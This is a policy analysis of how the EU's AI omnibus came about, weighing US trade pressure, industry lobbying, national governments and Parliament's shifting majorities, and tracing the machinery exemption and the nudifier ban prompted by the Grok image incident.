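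Draghi described the trade agreement as "largely on American terms" and said some people attributed this to Europe's dependence on the US for defence. It is therefore plausible that the Commission wanted to avoid another dispute with the US.

The content of the omnibus fits this explanation only loosely. Washington's most specific complaint about the AI Act concerned general-purpose models, but the Act's duties for those models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025, less than a week after the trade deal. The omnibus made one small concession in this area by proposing to remove the Commission's power to grant the Code of Practice "general validity" across the EU. The proposal did not end the dispute. Five days after it came out, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick was in Brussels, where he linked lower steel tariffs to changes in EU digital rules.

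### What companies asked for and what they got

European companies asked for something much closer to what the Commission eventually proposed. Euronews (2025) reported that the heads of more than 40 of them, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, wrote to von der Leyen in July to ask for a "two-year clock-stop" on the Act, covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. A Commission spokesman answered that there would be no clock-stop, no grace period and no pause. Four and a half months later, the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months.

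In January 2026 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared the omnibus with the papers that technology companies and their associations had sent to the Commission. *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes the demands beside the proposed text. CCIA, DigitalEurope, Dot Europe and ITI are trade associations with large American technology companies among their members.

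| Who asked | Demand | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Delay until at least 12 months after standards, codes or guidance are available | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with latest dates |
| DigitalEurope | Delay the high-risk duties until at least 12 months after standards are published | The same |
| Meta | Pause the implementation and enforcement of the Act | Delay mainly for high-risk systems |
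| DigitalEurope | Abolish registration and the databases | No registration for systems that providers exempt |
| Dot Europe | No registration for systems that providers exempt | As requested |
| Google and ITI | Allow sensitive data for correcting bias in all AI systems and models | As requested, under conditions |

The text does resemble the lobbyists' demands, but that does not prove the demands caused it. Someone concerned only about late standards might well have tied the start date to them without any lobbying, so we would expect a match on the delay whether or not the lobbying worked.

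Late standards give no reason to end registration, and ending it would have saved each affected company €100 by the Commission's own figures. The Commission argued that even this burden was disproportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. Officials may simply have found the duty pointless, but lobbying is a more likely explanation here than for the other changes, because the practical evidence is weakest and the match with a specific request is closest. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl overstate the effect when they write that the change removes any possibility of public oversight, since authorities could still ask for a provider's written assessment, although they would first have to find out that the system existed.

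The comparison's design also biases it, because the two groups looked for demands that matched and didn't show how many others the Commission ignored. The Commission received 513 responses to its call for evidence on the digital package in autumn 2025, many of them from businesses, so some matches were almost inevitable. Even some of the quoted demands failed, such as Meta's demand for a pause and the demand to abolish the databases.

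The campaigners add that the digital industry's annual spending on EU lobbying rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. This shows how much the industry cared, but the total covers lobbying on every digital law and doesn't show what the spending achieved. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists Apple, TikTok and DigitalEurope among those that rejected the Observatory's wider accusations about lobbying, while Google, Meta and Dot Europe did not respond.

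### Paris, Berlin and the other governments

On 18 November 2025, at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, France and Germany called for a twelve-month delay to the high-risk rules. This was consistent with their opposition two years earlier to binding rules for foundation models. The Commission published its proposal the next day, too soon for the summit to have shaped the text. For the listed high-risk uses, the latest date the Commission proposed for the rules to apply was four months later than the two governments had requested.

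But governments had been pressing for longer than that. In June, Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, asked for a pause. In September, PPC Land's *Former ECB chief demands GDPR cuts and AI Act pause* reported that several member states had for months wanted a delay. On 23 October, the leaders of all the member states called on the Commission to "swiftly bring forward" simplification packages, including on digital rules. This request is stronger evidence of pressure than the Berlin summit because it came earlier and the Commission cites it in its staff document. But the leaders asked for simplification in general and did not specify which duties to delay.

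The governments also stood to benefit. Many had failed to set up the authorities that the Act required, and some told the Commission that they lacked the money and specialists to supervise AI. A delay would give them more time, and moving supervision to the AI Office would leave them with less work. In their case, political pressure is hard to distinguish from practical evidence, because the governments asking for relief were partly responsible for the delays that justified it.

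## What the votes show about the 2024 election

The European election of June 2024 moved Parliament to the right, but Ursula von der Leyen stayed on as Commission president and her European People's Party remained the largest group. Most of the gains went to groups to its right. The Centre for European Reform's *The far right’s impact on the EU’s climate agenda* counts a record 191 of the 720 seats for far-right groups after the election and links their recent success to a backlash against climate policy. If the election changed AI policy, that was probably a side effect of people voting on other issues.

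### Who voted for the Act and who voted for the delay

The old Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and the new Parliament approved the AI omnibus on 16 June 2026. Between the two votes, the People's Party grew from 178 members to 184, and the European Conservatives and Reformists from 68 to 81. Further right, Identity and Democracy had 59 members at the first vote, and its successor, Patriots for Europe, had 85 at the second. A new hardline group, Europe of Sovereign Nations, had 27 members at the second vote.

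March 2024: 178 + 68 + 59 = 305 of 705 seats (43%)

June 2026: 184 + 81 + 85 + 27 = 377 of 718 seats (53%)

The 2024 figure leaves out right-wing members who belonged to no group, so the real shift was a little smaller. Still, the People's Party could now pass a law with support only from parties to its right. It could also keep working with the Socialists and the liberal Renew group, because the three together still held 397 seats.

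The table combines the European Parliament's 2024 and 2026 roll calls, as compiled in HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Each cell gives votes for, votes against and abstentions.

| Group | AI Act, March 2024 | AI omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
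| Renew Europe | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
| Identity and Democracy, then Patriots for Europe | 41–1–11 | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | – | 0–0–22 |
| The Left | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Non-attached members | 20–7–9 | 9–14–5 |
| Total | 523–46–49 | 423–57–174 |

Turnover alone does not explain this result. The People's Party, Socialists, Renew and Greens cast 373 of the 423 votes in favour. Those four groups had 492 seats in the old Parliament and 450 in the new one, so the old Parliament could easily have passed the same amendment if its members had voted along the same lines.

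Only 33 of the 174 members to the right of the People's Party who took part voted for the omnibus. Two years earlier, 79 of 112 such members had voted for the Act. Even if all 174 had voted against the omnibus, it would have passed by 390 votes to 225.

The right probably wanted to delay the high-risk rules as much as anyone, despite the abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that Piotr Müller, a Polish Conservative, said his group would abstain because the text did not go far enough in simplifying the rules and supporting AI development.

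Group membership also explains less for France than for most countries. In March 2024, 65 of the 73 French members who voted supported the Act, but only 7 of 73 supported the omnibus, and 57 abstained. Szczepanski (2026) notes in *AI Omnibus* that the French members of Renew and the Socialists largely abstained, while most members of their groups voted in favour. The abstentions are odd, given that the French government had publicly asked for a delay seven months earlier.

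### How a majority can matter without voting

A right-wing majority could still help the People's Party bargain before the final vote, even if the party never uses it. Suppose the Socialists want only a delay, while the People's Party also wants to exempt industrial products. If the People's Party needs Socialist votes, it may have to drop the exemption. If it can pass the exemption with the right instead, the Socialists may accept a limited version to avoid a broader one. The roll call would show the same centrist majority in both cases, even though the second law is looser.

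Something similar happened in 2025 with another omnibus, which cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and check their supply chains. According to the Centre for European Reform, the Socialists and Renew at first accepted a compromise only because the People's Party threatened to turn to the far right for votes. In October some Socialists rebelled in a secret vote and the compromise failed. The People's Party then carried out its threat and passed the package with the Conservatives and the Patriots on 13 November, as Euronews reported. The vote was 382 to 249, according to Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025).

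The Commission proposed the AI omnibus six days later, so everyone negotiating it knew the threat was credible. But the Centre found that large majorities, including the centre-left, had backed an earlier "stop the clock" law that only postponed the sustainability duties. The fight began when the People's Party wanted to change the duties themselves. By analogy, a delay to the AI Act would not have needed a right-wing majority, but an exemption might have.

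The amendments members tabled in February 2026 fit this pattern. *EU lawmakers' political priorities take shape in AI Act amendments* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes a clear divide between right and left. Centrists and conservatives wanted to exclude all industrial uses of AI from the Act and add more measures to help business. Progressive groups wanted stronger enforcement and tried to undo most of the Commission's proposals.

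Six weeks later the divide had almost disappeared. On 26 March Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists only five Socialists and no Conservatives or Patriots among those who opposed it or abstained. Most of the opposition came from the Left.

The position had something for both sides. It lightened the duties for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, partly meeting the demands of the centre and right. It also restored some safeguards that the Commission had wanted to remove and added a ban on "nudification" tools. The roll call does not show whether the Socialists accepted the product rules because they feared a worse version or because they considered the package a fair trade.

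The People's Party also had a right-wing majority available on the day it voted with the Socialists on AI. With that majority, Parliament voted 389 to 206 to open negotiations on a law for returning migrants who are in the EU illegally. Most Socialists and most of Renew voted against.

### The machinery dispute

By late April, Parliament, the Council and the Commission had agreed on how long to delay the high-risk duties, but they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety laws. An industrial robot with an AI safety component, for example, would have to meet both the EU's machinery law and the AI Act. Parliament wanted to leave such products, along with medical devices and others, to their own safety laws. The Council and the Commission refused, and the talks on 28 April collapsed after twelve hours.

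Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that there was speculation at the time that an "alternative majority" might pass the changes. Michael McNamara, a Renew member and one of Parliament's two rapporteurs, saw the point of removing overlaps but warned that moving AI rules into product laws could be "deregulatory rather than simplifying". More than 40 civil society organisations raised the same concern.

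Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* more bluntly accuses the People's Party and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen of finding a far-right majority to stall the talks, on orders from von der Leyen and Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. The Greens were a party to the negotiations, and Casovan's account, in which the Commission opposed the wider exemption, gives some reason to doubt the accusation. It does show that the Greens took the threat of a right-wing majority seriously. If Merz did intervene, that would suggest that a national government influenced the talks as much as the European election did.

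The deal of 7 May exempted only machinery, leaving medical devices and toys under the Act. Most of the Act's high-risk duties no longer apply directly to AI in machines, but the Commission must add corresponding health and safety requirements to the rules under the machinery law. The negotiators also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so an AI function that only assists the user or improves performance does not automatically count as high-risk if its failure would not endanger anyone.

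The right thought this was too little. The Patriots' motion to reject the deal failed by 468 votes to 135. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament to vote on Tuesday on simplifying EU rules* that the Conservatives proposed amendments stating that the Act does not cover research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, and tying the high-risk label to a genuine safety function. Parliament never voted on these amendments because a majority had already backed the compromise.

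Votes in favour fell from 569 in March to 423 in June, mainly because the three groups on the right withdrew their support. These groups accounted for 135 of the 174 abstentions. They had supported Parliament's opening position, which offered broader relief for products, but not the compromise with the Council.

The possibility of a right-wing majority may have helped secure the machinery exemption. It explains the delay much less well, because the Socialists supported the delay throughout and the governments in the Council also wanted it. The election may have had some influence through the choice of negotiators. A Socialist and a Renew member had led Parliament's work on the original Act, whereas McNamara led the work on the omnibus with Arba Kokalari of the People's Party. The European Parliament quotes Kokalari as telling entrepreneurs in the final debate that "we are pressing the pause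 button on the AI Act", while McNamara emphasised that the omnibus preserved the Act's structure.

### What Parliament and the Council changed

The Council had moved away from the Commission's proposal before the trilogue began. Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act* describes the governments' position of 13 March as restraining the Commission's ambitions. *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) compares the opening positions, and the law firm Cooley describes the final text.

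| Subject | Commission's proposal | Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the annex, such as hiring | Start depends on standards or other support, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Start on 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | Start depends on standards or other support, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | Start on 2 August 2028 |
| Registering systems that providers consider exempt | No longer required | Still required, in simpler form |
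| Sensitive data for correcting bias | Wider use, under conditions | Wider use, but only where strictly necessary |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for existing systems | Six more months | Four more months |
| Sexual images of real people without consent | No new ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |

Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the length of the delay no longer depends on when the late standards are ready. A provider of CV-sorting software now has until 2 December 2027 to comply, even if the standards are ready a year earlier. The final law therefore always gives the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

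The proposal included the trade associations' request to remove the registration duty, but Parliament and the Council both put the duty back. They also restored the stricter test for using sensitive data.

The training duty ended up in between. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI well enough, and the Commission and the member states must support them in developing that knowledge. Cooley thinks that companies will have less to prove but that the substance of the duty remains.

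Other changes are mostly administrative. Member states have an extra year, until August 2027, to set up a sandbox for testing new AI systems, and the AI Office will run one for the whole EU. The Office alone will supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except in areas such as policing, border control and finance, where national authorities keep the main role.

### The nudifier ban

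The ban on sexual images, which the Commission had not proposed, is the clearest case of an incident changing the Act. In the winter after the Commission proposed the omnibus, users of Grok, the AI assistant on Elon Musk's platform X, produced sexualised images of real people. Agence Europe's *European Commission confident of agreement between EU Council and European Parliament* refers to millions of such images of women and minors. By mid-March, both the Council's position and the Parliament committees' report contained a ban. Niestadt's comparison shows that both institutions wanted it before the trilogue started, although the law firm Lewis Silkin dates it to the trilogue.

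The wording of the ban also fits the incident. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. A provider may not sell a system designed to produce such material, or a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably produces it. A ban limited to specialised "nudifier" apps would have missed Grok, which has many other uses.

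The ban applies to organisations that use an AI system only if they use it to make such material. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The incident explains the ban, which tightened the Act in an amendment whose main purpose was to relax it. The existing omnibus made it easier to act quickly, because the Commission would otherwise have had to propose an amendment first. Partisan turnover does not explain the ban, since it had support from left to right, and neither do late standards or complaints about costs.

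### Reactions to the final law

Müller's complaint that the law loosened too little was common on the right. According to Pisonero Hernández, the Patriots, the Sovereign Nations and Renew thought the simplification did not go far enough, though most of Renew voted for it. In its analysis *Omnibus agreement*, the law firm Linklaters judged that the Commission had proposed only modest simplifications and that the trilogue had watered them down. The firm still welcomed the delay and the changes for machinery.

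The Greens and the Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail" and had no need to reopen the Act, but both welcomed the nudifier ban. Most of the Left voted against the omnibus, while 35 of the 46 Greens who took part voted for it. By June, rejecting the deal would have meant losing the ban and letting the high-risk duties start within seven weeks, before the standards were ready. A Green could reasonably vote yes and still believe the Commission should never have proposed the amendment.

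The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo objected for a different reason. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she called the nudifier ban a good rule but argued that the rest mostly provided more time. She thinks the Act's main problems are in its design. The same standards are supposed to work for healthcare, policing and education, and too few outside assessors are qualified to check products under several laws at once. A later deadline fixes neither problem, though it may help with the simpler problem of unfinished standards. Raposo supports lighter rules but complains that companies will spend the extra time as uncertain as before.
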